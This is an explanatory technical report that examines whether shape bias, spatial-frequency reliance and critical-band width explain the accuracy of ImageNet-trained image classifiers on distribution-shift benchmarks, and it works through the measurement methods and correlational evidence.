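# Do shape bias, spectral bias and critical frequency bands explain how ImageNet models generalise under distribution shift?

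## The hypothesis and the tests of generalisation

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers have used since the early 2010s to train and compare image classifiers, which are programs that name the object in a picture. In the standard task, a classifier learns from more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, such as goldfish, parachute and acoustic guitar, and researchers test it on another 50,000, called the validation set. The usual score is top-1 accuracy, the percentage of images for which the classifier's top-ranked class matches the label.

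A good score on the validation set does not carry over to other kinds of picture. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) compares 48 classifiers. According to its supplement, the original ResNet-50, a very ordinary classifier, correctly classifies 76.15% of the validation photographs. Its accuracy averages 41.12% when noise, blur, fog and similar distortions are added to the same photographs, and is 24.09% on black-and-white sketches of the same 1,000 classes. An attacker can reduce its accuracy to 18.39% by shifting each colour value by at most half a step on the usual scale of 0 to 255, a change no person would notice.

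ResNet-50 is a convolutional network with 50 layers. Each layer slides small filters over the image, or over the previous layer's output, and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. Early layers therefore respond to small areas of the image and later layers to larger ones. Shortcut connections carry signals past some of the layers, which makes a network this deep easier to train. The main alternative design, the vision transformer, cuts the image into patches and lets every layer combine information from all of them. Tendencies built into a design like these are called inductive biases. They differ from the biases in this report's title, which researchers measure on the trained model.

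A distribution shift is a systematic difference between a model's training images and its test images. In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on test images collected in the same way as the training images. The question is why accuracy falls so far under shifts that people handle with hardly any difficulty.

### What the hypothesis claims

One proposed explanation starts from differences between these models and human vision. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made images with the shape of one class and the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Shape bias is the share of answers that matched the shape class, out of those that matched either class. It was 95.9% for people and 22.1% for a ResNet-50.

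People and classifiers also differ in how they use spatial frequency. The Fourier transform expresses an image as a sum of striped wave patterns that vary in direction, strength and fineness. A pattern's spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles that fit across the image. Low frequencies carry the coarse layout and high frequencies the fine detail. In an image 224 pixels wide, the usual input size for these models, the finest possible horizontal pattern has 112 cycles. A low-pass filter removes the fine patterns and leaves a blurred picture, while a high-pass filter removes the coarse ones and leaves faint edges and grain. People recognise blurred pictures easily. Classifiers do poorly on them but can classify some high-pass images that look like noise to people. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) describes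 convolutional networks as relying on high-frequency, textural patterns that people consider superficial.

The third difference is the width of the critical band, the range of spatial frequencies in which added noise stops an observer from recognising objects. In people it is about one octave (a doubling of frequency). Gavrikov and Keuper summarise earlier measurements in which the models' bands were significantly wider, so noise at frequencies harmless to people still impaired the models' recognition.

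The hypothesis is that these differences explain the failures, and each has a plausible mechanism. A sketch keeps an object's shape but discards its texture, so a model that classifies by texture has little information to use. Many common distortions and most adversarial changes to ImageNet pictures mainly affect high frequencies, which should hurt a model that depends on them. A wide critical band means that noise can disrupt the model at more frequencies. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, call the version about texture the "Texture Bias" hypothesis, and Geirhos and colleagues had already concluded that training a network towards shape should make it more robust.

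The argument assumes that people generalise well. This is reasonable for the tests in this literature. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, note that snow, blur, pixelation and abstract changes of style do not confuse people. However, when Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, tested 58 vision models and 19 people on six deliberately artificial distortions, the best models matched or beat the best people. Many of those models had been trained on huge collections of images from the web, where blurred and noisy pictures are common, so the distortions in older tests are hardly a shift for them. The hypothesis is therefore best read as a claim about models trained on ImageNet alone.

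The comparison with people is weak evidence that shape bias causes robustness, because people also differ from a ResNet-50 in many other ways, including a lifetime of visual experience, two eyes and a body. Any of these differences might make human vision robust, with shape bias merely accompanying it.

### Four meanings of "explain"

The claim that a bias explains generalisation can mean at least four things, and evidence for one may have little bearing on the others.

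If the hypothesis is right, models with a more human-like bias generalise better, and a new model's bias score should help predict its accuracy under shift. Studies test this by measuring the bias and accuracy of a collection of models, and most summarise the relation with a correlation. Spearman correlation ranks the models by bias and by accuracy and compares the two rankings. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, then, without ties, r = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)). Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. A relation that rises and then falls can give a correlation near 0, so the scatterplot is needed as well.

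With few models, a sizeable r can arise by chance. Gavrikov and Keuper check for this with a permutation test, in which they shuffle the pairing of biases and accuracies many times and count how often the resulting correlation is as large as the real one. Other studies report variance explained, the share of the spread in accuracy that a fitted line accounts for. For a straight line through one predictor, this is the square of the ordinary correlation coefficient, so a correlation of 0.7 explains about half the variance. Explaining variance in this statistical sense does not imply causation.

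The main threat to prediction is confounding, where a third factor affects both quantities. Suppose vision transformers had more shape bias than convolutional networks and, for an unrelated reason, coped better with noise. A study that pooled the two designs would find a correlation between shape bias and robustness even if there were none within either design. For this reason, Gavrikov and Keuper compare only ResNet-50 models trained without outside data. In-distribution accuracy can also be a confounder, since a model that is better at classifying ordinary photographs is usually better at classifying distorted ones too.

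The human-like bias is *necessary* if no model generalises well without it. A single counterexample refutes this claim, whereas only a wide search that finds none can support it. On a scatterplot with the bias on the horizontal axis and accuracy under shift on the vertical, the upper left corner is empty if the bias is necessary.

The human-like bias is *sufficient* if every model that has it generalises well, so that the lower right corner is empty. Again, a single counterexample refutes this. Bias and accuracy are both matters of degree, so claims of necessity and sufficiency are vague until someone specifies how much bias, and how much accuracy on which test. The two can be strongly correlated even if a few models fall in either corner.

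In the causal sense, a bias explains generalisation if changing the bias changes generalisation. This is the sense that matters to anyone who wants to build better models, and correlations across existing models cannot establish it. The evidence has to come from experiments that train the same architecture twice, with a single difference in training that shifts the bias.

Usually that difference is a form of data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, such as rotated, noisy or repainted ones. Augmentation never changes only one thing. Repainting photographs in the style of random artworks makes texture useless as a clue, but it also makes the training images far more varied. If the network then becomes more accurate on noisy images, either change may be responsible. A convincing experiment has to separate them, for instance with an augmentation that adds as much variety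 but leaves the bias unchanged. If accuracy improves just as much with that augmentation, the shift in bias does not explain the improvement.

### The test sets

"Generalisation", like "explain", is a loose word. In practice it means a score on particular test sets. The table gives the accuracies of the original ResNet-50 from the supplement to *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*.

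| Test | What differs from the validation photographs | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | nothing | 76.15 |
| ImageNet-ReaL | the labels | 86.50 |
| ImageNet-V2 | new photographs, same procedure | 63.14 |
| ImageNet-C | 19 artificial distortions, five severities | 41.12 |
| ImageNet-C̄ | 10 further distortions | 39.70 |
| ImageNet-A | photographs that ResNet-50 models misclassified | 0.03 |
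| ImageNet-R | paintings, toys, cartoons and other renditions | 36.16 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | black-and-white sketches | 24.09 |
| Stylized ImageNet | texture replaced by that of paintings | 37.12 |
| PGD attack | tiny changes computed against the model | 18.39 |

Gavrikov and Keuper count ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-ReaL, along with the validation set, as in-distribution. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-V2, a set of 10,000 new photographs gathered by repeating the original collection procedure on Flickr images uploaded in a similar period. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking of models hardly changed. Each extra point on the old set corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one, which is evidence against the suspicion that researchers had tuned their models to the old images. Recht and colleagues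 concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidates, accuracies returned almost exactly to their original levels.

ImageNet-ReaL keeps the validation photographs and replaces their labels. Many pictures show more than one thing, and the original label names only one. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) reports that the reassessed labels remove more than half of the labelling mistakes. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) re-annotated 625 of the classes and found that roughly 40% of the images had several valid labels and about 5% had none. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) re-annotates the validation set and traces how such errors pass into the benchmarks derived from it.

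The ReaL scores in Gavrikov and Keuper's table should also be read with some caution. Each equals, to two decimals, a whole number divided by 326, which suggests that the scores were computed on a few hundred images instead of the full set. Sampling error alone would then be about two points, enough to change the ranking of models of similar quality.

ImageNet-C measures robustness to distortion. Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 kinds of corruption, including camera noise, motion blur, frost and JPEG compression, to the ImageNet validation photographs at five severities each. They also supplied four extra kinds, and Gavrikov and Keuper use all 19. The original protocol divides a model's error on each corruption by that of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, so that hard corruptions do not dominate the score. Gavrikov and Keuper instead report plain average accuracy. ImageNet-C̄ adds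 ten corruptions chosen to look different from those in ImageNet-C, so it provides a check on models whose training happened to resemble the first set.

Unlike a corruption, an adversarial attack tailors the change in an image to the model. Write f(x) for the class that a model assigns to image x, and y for the correct class. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as the average probability that f(c(x)) = y over a range of corruptions c. Adversarial robustness is the worst-case accuracy, measured when an attacker adds to each x the most harmful change δ within a small size limit. Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for such a change iteratively. At each step, it computes how the model's error would respond to a small change in each pixel, moves all the pixels in the direction that raises the error, and trims the total change if it exceeds the limit.

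Gavrikov and Keuper use 40 steps and cap the change at 0.5/255 of the brightness range. They chose this small cap because ordinary models are highly susceptible to stronger attacks. Adversarial training, a defence against such attacks, runs an attack of this kind during training and teaches the model the correct labels for the altered images. It tends to reduce accuracy on ordinary photographs, and adversarially trained models often form a separate group in the comparisons that follow.

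ImageNet-A needs more care than the other tests because its creators chose the images using the architecture under study. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) downloaded photographs for 200 ImageNet classes and ran two ResNet-50 models on them. They discarded every image that the models classified correctly in any of ten crops, and every image for which either model gave the true class more than 15% confidence. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 passed this filter. After a further step to vary the types of error, the researchers picked 80 by hand. The full set contains 7,500 unaltered photographs, on which they estimate human accuracy at about 90%.

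The original ResNet-50 therefore scores near zero by construction, with 0.03% accuracy, or two images. Another ResNet-50 in the same table, listed under adversarial training but with an attack budget of zero, has nearly the same accuracy on the validation set (75.81%) and scores 1.85% on ImageNet-A. The photographs are hard for other designs too. DenseNet-121, a convolutional network that played no part in the selection, scores about 2%. A rise from 0.03% to 2% may show only that the second model was not the one used to select the images, so it is not evidence of better generalisation.

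ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and Stylized ImageNet keep the object but change how it is depicted, so they are the natural datasets in which to look for an effect of shape bias. Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-R from 30,000 renditions of 200 classes, including embroidery, origami, graffiti and tattoos. ImageNet's original annotators were told to exclude paintings and drawings, so the training set contains few of them. Wang and colleagues assembled ImageNet-Sketch from image searches for "sketch of" followed by the class name, with 50 pictures for each of the 1,000 classes. Geirhos and colleagues made Stylized ImageNet by repainting ImageNet photographs in the style of randomly chosen paintings, which leaves the global shape largely intact while local texture no longer indicates the class.

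The percentages in the table cannot be compared across rows because the tests have different numbers of classes. Stylized ImageNet, as Gavrikov and Keuper use it, has only 16 broad classes, so random guessing would score about 6%. The drop in accuracy on ImageNet-R is larger than it appears in the table. Hendrycks and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 had an error rate of 7.9% on ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes and 63.9% on the renditions, a gap of 56 percentage points.

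That gap is an alternative to accuracy as a measure of generalisation, and the two can give different results. In the same experiments, an adversarially trained model had a smaller gap, 43.5 points, although it made more errors than the plain ResNet-50 on the renditions and far more on the photographs. Gavrikov and Keuper correlate the biases with accuracy, and a study that used the gap instead could rank the same models differently.

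The tests in the table also do not cover every kind of shift. Hendrycks and colleagues trained models on photographs of North American shop fronts and tested them on French ones. Error rates roughly doubled whichever augmentation they used, including ones that had helped on ImageNet-R. They attribute this partly to differences in building architecture and storefront design, which are changes in content and have little to do with texture or noise.

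## How shape bias, frequency reliance and the critical band are measured

Researchers measure all three biases by testing a trained model on altered images and computing scores from counts of its answers. They use one number for shape bias, two for frequency reliance and three for the critical band.

### Shape bias

The simplest way to test whether an observer relies on shape or texture is to remove one of the two. Geirhos and colleagues did this with black silhouettes and edge drawings, and networks recognised both far less often than people did. This result is hard to interpret because the networks had been trained on photographs, not silhouettes or line drawings, and might have failed because the images were unfamiliar, whichever cue they preferred. A cue-conflict image partly avoids this problem because it looks more like a photograph. It contains shape and texture cues for different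 classes, so the observer's answer shows which cue it used.

Geirhos and colleagues define shape as the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including those inside its outline, and texture as an image region whose statistics are the same everywhere. Each conflict image combines the shape from one picture with the texture from another. The shapes came from 160 photographs of single objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday classes. The classes are five animals (bear, bird, cat, dog and elephant), five vehicles (airplane, bicycle, boat, car and truck) and six household objects (bottle, chair, clock, keyboard, knife and oven). The textures came from 48 other pictures, three per class. The animal textures were usually patches of skin or fur. A bottle has no comparable surface, so its texture pictures showed many bottles side by side.

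The test uses only source pictures that four standard networks (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50) all classified correctly. If a network could not recognise a texture on its own, its failure to classify by that texture when shape and texture conflict would not show which cue it relies on more.

They then blended the pictures by style transfer, a technique that relies on a trained convolutional network. The network's filter responses to the object photograph, position by position, represent its content. For the texture picture, the method records only how strongly each pair of filters responds together, summed over all positions. If F_ik is the response of filter i at position k, the entry for filters i and j is

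G_ij = Σ_k F_ik F_jk.

The sum records which kinds of local pattern occur but not where they are. An algorithm starts from an initial image and adjusts its pixels step by step until the responses to it resemble those to the object photograph and the sums for it resemble those for the texture. A ResNet-50 gave the original cat photograph a 71.1% probability of being a tabby cat. It gave the version with elephant skin a 63.9% probability of being an Indian elephant, and no kind of cat was among its top three classes.

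Geirhos and colleagues made five images for each of the 16 × 16 combinations of shape class and texture class, 1,280 in all. The analysis excludes the 80 images in which the two classes are the same, such as a bicycle with bicycle texture, because they contain no conflict. This leaves 1,200 images.

Ten people classified the images in a laboratory. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that limited further processing in the brain and made the comparison with the networks fairer. The participant then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 category icons. The instructions mentioned neither shape nor texture and said there was no right or wrong answer. For the networks, the researchers mapped the 1,000 ImageNet classes to the same 16 categories, so "tabby cat", for example, counts as "cat".

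Let n_s be the number of answers that match the shape class and n_t the number that match the texture class. Then

shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t).

Suppose a model assigns 150 of the 1,200 images to the shape class, 450 to the texture class and 600 to some other class. Its shape bias is 150/(150 + 450) = 0.25. The calculation excludes the 600 other answers, so a model with 300 shape answers and 900 texture answers would also score 0.25, although it recognised one of the two cues in every image.

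Studies also differ in how they combine classes. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023), Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues compute the score for each object class and average the results. If a model gives 30 shape and 10 texture answers for cats, and 5 and 45 for clocks, the class scores are 0.75 and 0.10, and their average is 0.43. Pooling the answers instead gives 35/90, or 0.39.

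In the original experiment, every network preferred texture, with a shape bias of 0.17 for VGG-16, 0.22 for ResNet-50, 0.31 for GoogLeNet and 0.43 for AlexNet. People preferred shape. When Geirhos and colleagues told another ten participants to ignore the shapes and click on the texture class, they still showed a substantial shape bias.

Papers report the human score as either 0.96 or 0.99. The first is rounded from the 95.9% in the original experiment, a figure Gavrikov and Keuper also use. Subramanian and colleagues take 0.99 from Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021). *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, the 2021 paper, compared people with 52 models. It reused the existing human answers to the 1,280 cue-conflict images, so both figures seem to describe the same people.

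Subramanian and colleagues do not explain the higher figure. They describe shape bias as the fraction of all images that an observer assigns to the shape class, but that would lower the human score, because answers that match neither class would count against the observer. Both 0.96 and 0.99 are still far from the networks' scores.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) raise a more serious doubt about the images in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, where they argue that style transfer often leaves one of the cues unrecognisable. Geirhos and colleagues had checked their result with a second kind of conflict image, made by cutting a texture to the outline of another object. People again favoured shape, but the networks' preference for texture was weaker than with style transfer. A model's score therefore depends partly on how the researcher creates the conflict.

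### Frequency reliance

Frequency reliance measures how much of a model's accuracy survives when a filter removes part of the spatial-frequency range. Gavrikov and Keuper build the filters from the Fourier transform. For an image 224 pixels wide and high, the transform produces a grid of 224 × 224 entries, each of which describes one wave pattern. The centre of the grid holds the average brightness, and the patterns become finer towards the edges. If X is the image, F the transform and M_f a grid of ones and zeros called a mask, the filtered image is

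X′ = F⁻¹(F(X) ∘ M_f),

where ∘ multiplies the two grids entry by entry and F⁻¹ turns the result back into a picture. In a low-pass mask, the ones form a square around the centre. The cutoff f sets how far the square extends towards the edge. At f = 0.3 it reaches 33 of the 112 steps, so horizontal and vertical patterns of up to 33 cycles per image survive. The high-pass mask swaps the ones and zeros.

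Gavrikov and Keuper's cutoff percentages apply along each axis of the spectrum. Their 30% low-pass filter, which they describe as keeping the lowest 30% of the spectrum, therefore keeps a square of 66 × 66 of the 224 × 224 entries, or about 9%. The four cutoffs they use, 10, 20, 30 and 40%, keep roughly 1, 4, 9 and 15% of the entries. The square also keeps higher frequencies along the diagonals than along the axes, because its corners are further from the centre than its sides. At a cutoff of 30%, some diagonal patterns of about 47 cycles pass through.

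For each filter, they divide the accuracy on the filtered images by the accuracy on the unfiltered ones. They then average the four ratios:

frequency reliance = ¼ Σ_f (accuracy at cutoff f / unfiltered accuracy).

Tests with the low-pass filters measure low-frequency reliance, and tests with the high-pass filters measure high-frequency reliance. The table shows an example calculation for a hypothetical model that classifies 80% of unfiltered images correctly.

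| Cutoff | Boundary (cycles per image) | Low-pass accuracy (%) | Ratio | High-pass accuracy (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | 20 | 0.25 | 1.6 | 0.020 |
| 20% | 22 | 48 | 0.60 | 0.8 | 0.010 |
| 30% | 33 | 64 | 0.80 | 0.4 | 0.005 |
| 40% | 44 | 72 | 0.90 | 0.4 | 0.005 |
| Average | | | 0.64 | | 0.01 |

These averages are close to the real scores of the original ResNet-50, which are 0.63 and 0.01.

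Gavrikov and Keuper average over several cutoffs because there is no agreed boundary between low and high frequencies. The two scores therefore cover overlapping ranges, with patterns between 11 and 44 cycles passing through some of the low-pass filters and some of the high-pass ones.

Dividing by unfiltered accuracy compensates for differences in general ability, but it can give a higher ratio to a model that classifies fewer filtered images correctly. For example, a model that falls from 60% to 45% under a filter has a ratio of 0.75, while one that falls from 80% to 56% has a ratio of 0.70. The ratio exceeds 1 if a filter improves accuracy.

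Unlike the shares of shape and texture answers, low- and high-frequency reliance do not add up to 1. A model can score high on both, or low on both if it needs coarse and fine detail together. Each score measures how well the model tolerates one kind of filtering, although the papers call these scores "biases", which suggests a preference between two alternatives.

The test follows *High-frequency component helps explain the generalization of convolutional neural networks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020). Gavrikov and Keuper summarise that study as showing that classifiers did poorly on blurred pictures but reached high accuracy on high-pass ones that resemble noise. A network can therefore learn to identify an object's class from fine patterns that people can't see, because ordinary training rewards any pattern that goes with the correct label.

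The effect seems to be more extreme in small images than in ImageNet pictures. A high-frequency reliance of 0.01 means that the original ResNet-50 correctly classifies, on average, about 1% of the high-pass images or slightly less. That is several times the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes, but still very low. Most of the evidence that this model depends on fine detail comes from the accuracy it loses when a low-pass filter removes that detail. Some of this loss may occur because heavily blurred photographs look unlike the training images.

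Contrast also affects whether people can recognise high-pass images. Fine patterns in natural images are usually faint, and the high-pass filter does not amplify them. When Gavrikov and Keuper rescaled the brightness of some high-pass images, a resemblance to the original objects became visible. People therefore fail on these images partly because the patterns are so faint.

"Spectral bias" has another meaning in machine learning. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019) use it in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* for the tendency of networks to learn low-frequency functions first. Frequency in this sense describes how rapidly the network's output changes as its input changes, so a low-frequency function is smooth.

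A simple example shows that the two kinds of frequency are independent. Suppose a model multiplies each pixel of an image by the matching pixel in a pattern of the finest possible stripes, then outputs the sum. This function is linear, so it is as smooth as a function can be without being constant, but it responds only to the finest spatial detail. A network can therefore learn smooth functions first and still rely on high spatial frequencies.

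### The critical band

The critical-band test comes from research on hearing. In 1940 Harvey Fletcher described a method for finding which sound frequencies a listener uses to detect a tone. The experimenter plays the tone with noise limited to a range of frequencies. The noise makes the tone harder to hear mainly when its frequencies are close to the tone's, and the range in which it interferes is called the critical band. In 1994 Joshua Solomon and Denis Pelli applied the method to vision, using letters instead of tones and spatial frequency instead of sound frequency.

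Subramanian and colleagues report that people identify letters through a single narrow frequency channel, whatever the alphabet, font or size. Earlier studies measured this channel as 1.6 ± 0.7 octaves wide, and the channel for detecting simple striped patterns as 1 to 2 octaves wide. Recognising objects in photographs might need a wider channel, since real objects have features of many sizes. To find out, Subramanian and colleagues ran the test on 14 people and 76 networks.

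They used 1,100 ImageNet photographs from the same 16 classes as the cue-conflict test. They converted the photographs to greyscale because the noise is hard to define for colour images. They also reduced the contrast to 20%, because at full contrast strong noise would push many pixel values beyond black or white, and clipping them to that range would change the noise.

Random noise was added to each picture, confined to one of seven octave-wide frequency bands centred on 1.75, 3.5, 7, 14, 28, 56 and 112 cycles per image. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.16 in brightness. With the noise-free condition, this makes 4 × 7 + 1 = 29 conditions, with only a few dozen images in each.

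The 14 participants worked online and, unlike those in the cue-conflict experiment, could look at each picture for as long as they liked. The researchers discarded the data of anyone who scored below 50% without noise. The same requirement ruled out 12 of the 88 networks they collected.

For each band, the researchers then find the threshold, the noise strength at which accuracy first falls below 50%. Suppose an observer scores 85% without noise, and 80, 68, 45 and 20% with noise in the 28-cycle band at strengths of 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.16. The threshold is therefore 0.08. The researchers convert thresholds to whole numbers: 4 for 0.02, 3 for 0.04, 2 for 0.08, 1 for 0.16, and 0 if accuracy stays above 50% even at the strongest noise. A higher number means greater sensitivity, and this observer gets a 2.

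Each observer now has seven numbers, one per band. The researchers fit a bell-shaped Gaussian curve to them,

f(x) = A exp(−(x − μ)² / (2σ²)),

where x numbers the bands from 0 (1.75 cycles) to 6 (112 cycles). A is the height of the curve, μ the position of its peak and σ its spread. Three properties of the channel follow from these:

- bandwidth in octaves = 2σ√(ln 4)
- centre frequency in cycles per image = 1.75 × 2^μ
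- peak noise sensitivity = 2^(A−4)

The bandwidth is the full width of the curve at half its height. The curve falls to half its height at a distance d from the peak, where exp(−d²/(2σ²)) = ½. Solving for d gives σ√(2 ln 2) = σ√(ln 4), so the bandwidth is 2σ√(ln 4). It is measured in octaves because each step in x doubles the frequency. For the same reason, the centre frequency is 1.75 × 2^μ. Peak noise sensitivity halves each time the height drops by one step, which corresponds to tolerating noise twice as strong.

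The fit to the averaged human data has A = 4.00, μ = 4.50 and σ = 0.42. The bandwidth is 2 × 0.42 × 1.177 = 0.99 octaves, or 1.00 before σ is rounded. The centre is 1.75 × 2^4.5 = 39.6 cycles per image, and the peak sensitivity is 2^0 = 1. The channel runs from 28 to 56 cycles per image, half an octave on either side of the centre. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that people recognise photographed objects through the same one-octave channel they use for letters and stripes.

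The figure of 1.00 octave is a rough estimate because it depends on two neighbouring bands and on the assumption that the curve between them is Gaussian. The fitted curve has a height of about 2 at 28 and 56 cycles and almost 0 in every other band. Its peak of 4 lies halfway between those two bands, where nobody took a measurement. Fitting a curve to each person separately gave an average width of 1.43 octaves, with a spread of 0.54. It is safer to say that the human channel is between one and two octaves wide.

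Subramanian and colleagues report network bandwidths from 2.30 octaves, for the vision transformer ViT-B, to 5.98 octaves, for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The parameters in their supplement do not quite support this range. The table applies the three formulas to some of these parameters.

| Observer | A | μ | σ | Bandwidth (octaves) | Centre (cycles per image) | Peak noise sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
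| People, averaged | 4.00 | 4.50 | 0.42 | 1.0 | 39.6 | 1.00 |
| Noisy Student | 3.49 | 4.20 | 0.97 | 2.3 | 32.2 | 0.70 |
| ViT-B | 2.63 | 4.30 | 1.49 | 3.5 | 34.5 | 0.39 |
| ResNet-50 | 3.51 | 4.49 | 1.69 | 4.0 | 39.3 | 0.71 |
| SqueezeNet | 4.25 | 4.21 | 3.76 | 8.9 | 32.4 | 1.19 |

The lower end of the range seems to belong to Noisy Student, a convolutional network trained on 300 million images, not to ViT-B. The upper end is also uncertain. SqueezeNet, a very compact network, has a measured width of 8.9 octaves, but the supplement lists it as too inaccurate to test, along with the adversarially trained ResNet-50 that supposedly marks the upper end. A width of 8.9 octaves also exceeds the seven octaves that the noise covered, so it can only mean that noise harmed performance in nearly every band. None of this affects the main finding, because every network's channel is wider than the averaged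 human one.

The ResNet-50's channel has almost the same centre as the human channel but is wider. It extends two octaves to either side, from about 10 cycles per image to beyond the finest detail the image can hold. Noise at 14 or 112 cycles per image therefore impairs the network, although people can ignore it. Subramanian and colleagues then related the three channel properties to shape bias and adversarial robustness.

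### Why removing a band differs from adding noise to it

Both the filter test and the noise test are supposed to show which frequencies a model uses, so it is tempting to treat them as two versions of one measurement. They can give opposite answers. Suppose a model decides between two classes with the score

s = aL + bH,

where L is the evidence from low frequencies, H the evidence from high frequencies, and a and b are the weights that the model gives them. It chooses the first class if s is positive.

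A filter that removes the high frequencies sets H to 0, and the answer stays correct if L alone favours the right class. Noise n in the high band changes the score to aL + b(H + n), and if b is large, the noise can outweigh the evidence from both bands. So a model whose low- and high-frequency evidence usually agree may do well under either filter and still be vulnerable to noise in either band. In the extreme case where the high frequencies contain no useful evidence but the model still gives them weight, removing them doesn't reduce accuracy, but adding noise to them does.

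Filtering tests whether the remaining frequencies are enough for recognition, while noise tests whether disturbing one band affects the decision. A model can rely heavily on low frequencies and still have a very wide critical band. Subramanian and colleagues note that the two methods also give different results in people.

### Changes to the critical-band test

Gavrikov and Keuper measured their 48 models with the same greyscale, low-contrast images, noise bands and Gaussian fit, but made three changes to the method.

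The original test used a different set of only about 30 pictures in each condition, so a condition could seem harder because its pictures happened to be difficult. Gavrikov and Keuper instead show all 50,000 validation images in every condition, which removes this source of error and most of the random variation.

They also score answers against all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The original test used 16 because people cannot memorise 1,000, but Gavrikov and Keuper tested no people. Telling apart 1,000 classes is much harder, so a 50% threshold is not comparable between the two tests.

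The third change deals with this by dividing each accuracy by the model's accuracy on the grey, low-contrast images without noise, and finds the noise strength at which this ratio falls below 50%. Suppose an adversarially trained model classifies only 40% of the noise-free grey images correctly. In the original test, it is below the accuracy threshold before any noise is added, so every band counts as critical and no meaningful curve can be fitted. After normalisation, a band's threshold is the noise strength that brings accuracy below 20%.

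With 1,000 classes, normalisation is necessary even for ordinary models. It reduces the fitted bandwidth for the original ResNet-50 from 11,295 octaves to 5.67, and the normalised fit has a centre frequency of 54.7 cycles per image.

Subramanian and colleagues had considered a similar normalisation for their own test, and on the networks they tried it gave channels very similar to the original ones. They decided against it because it measures each network's accuracy relative to its own starting point, which makes the thresholds hard to compare between networks. A model that starts at 80% accuracy has to lose 40 percentage points to reach the threshold, while one that starts at 40% has to lose only 20. Gavrikov and Keuper accept this drawback so that they can include strongly adversarially trained models. They also acknowledge that the 50% threshold is arbitrary with or without normalisation.

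The two versions of the test are not interchangeable. The ResNet-50 in Subramanian and colleagues' supplement has a bandwidth of 4.0 octaves, compared with 5.67 in the revised test. When Gavrikov and Keuper measured their own models with both 16 and 1,000 classes, the results did not correlate. The human value of one octave comes from the original test, so it can't be validly compared with bandwidths from the revised one.

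## Correlations across models of many architectures

The best correlational support for the hypothesis comes from studies that compare dozens or hundreds of models of different designs. Biases and accuracies vary widely across these models, so a real relation between them should be easy to see. However, the models also differ in architecture, size, training data and training method, which confounds the comparison.

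### Shape bias and training data

Geirhos and colleagues (2021) compared people with 52 models on 17 test sets. Twelve consist of photographs with a graded change, such as noise, lower contrast, rotation or low-pass filtering. The other five contain sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, stylised pictures and the cue-conflict images. Ninety people classified the pictures into the usual 16 categories, in 85,120 trials.

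Of the 52 models, 24 were ordinary convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. The rest included vision transformers, adversarially trained networks, networks trained without labels, and networks trained on up to about a billion images.

Training data had the largest effect on accuracy. Convolutional networks trained on 14 million, 300 million and 940 million images did better on the altered pictures than a small vision transformer trained on the standard one million. One of them, Noisy Student, beat people by a wide margin overall. Architecture also affected accuracy. Vision transformers trained on one million images were more accurate than standard convolutional networks, and training on 14 million improved them.

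Shape bias followed a similar pattern. Subramanian and colleagues tested the same networks and some others, and found that most scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Vision transformers and convolutional networks with very large training sets had most of the higher scores. The models that cope best with distortion therefore tend to be more shape-biased, as the hypothesis predicts.

Adversarially trained networks are an exception, and they show that a high shape bias is not sufficient for robustness to distortion. Geirhos and colleagues included five ResNet-50 models trained against attacks of different strengths. Stronger training gave the networks a higher shape bias, above that of nearly every other model, but also made them more vulnerable to ordinary distortions. Rotating the pictures by 90 degrees cut their accuracy by 50%.

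The same study shows how easily comparisons across models can suggest the wrong cause. Three networks trained with SimCLR, a method that learns from unlabelled images, did unusually well on noisy, low-contrast and high-pass pictures. The advantage seems to come from SimCLR's heavy data augmentation, which includes colour distortion and blur, rather than from learning without labels. Geirhos and colleagues tested networks trained on labelled images with the same augmentation, and these generalised just as well.

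### The critical band, shape bias and adversarial accuracy

Subramanian and colleagues compared critical band properties with shape bias in 76 networks. Bandwidth alone explained 29% of the variance in shape bias (a correlation of about −0.54). Networks with narrower bands had more shape bias, and people, who had the narrowest band and the highest shape bias, fit the trend. A linear model that used bandwidth, centre frequency and peak noise sensitivity explained 51% of the variance.

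This is a substantial relation between two of the human-like biases, but it rests on fewer than 76 independent observations, because many of the networks are different sizes of the same design. The band measurements are also coarse, because each of the seven thresholds can take only five values. In the supplement, ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and a ResNet-50 trained with 940 million images have exactly the same fitted curve, so any difference in shape bias among them must have another source.

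The results for adversarial robustness are much weaker. Across all 76 networks, only peak noise sensitivity was significantly related to accuracy under attack. When Subramanian and colleagues fitted the adversarially trained networks separately, the three band properties explained 66% of the variance.

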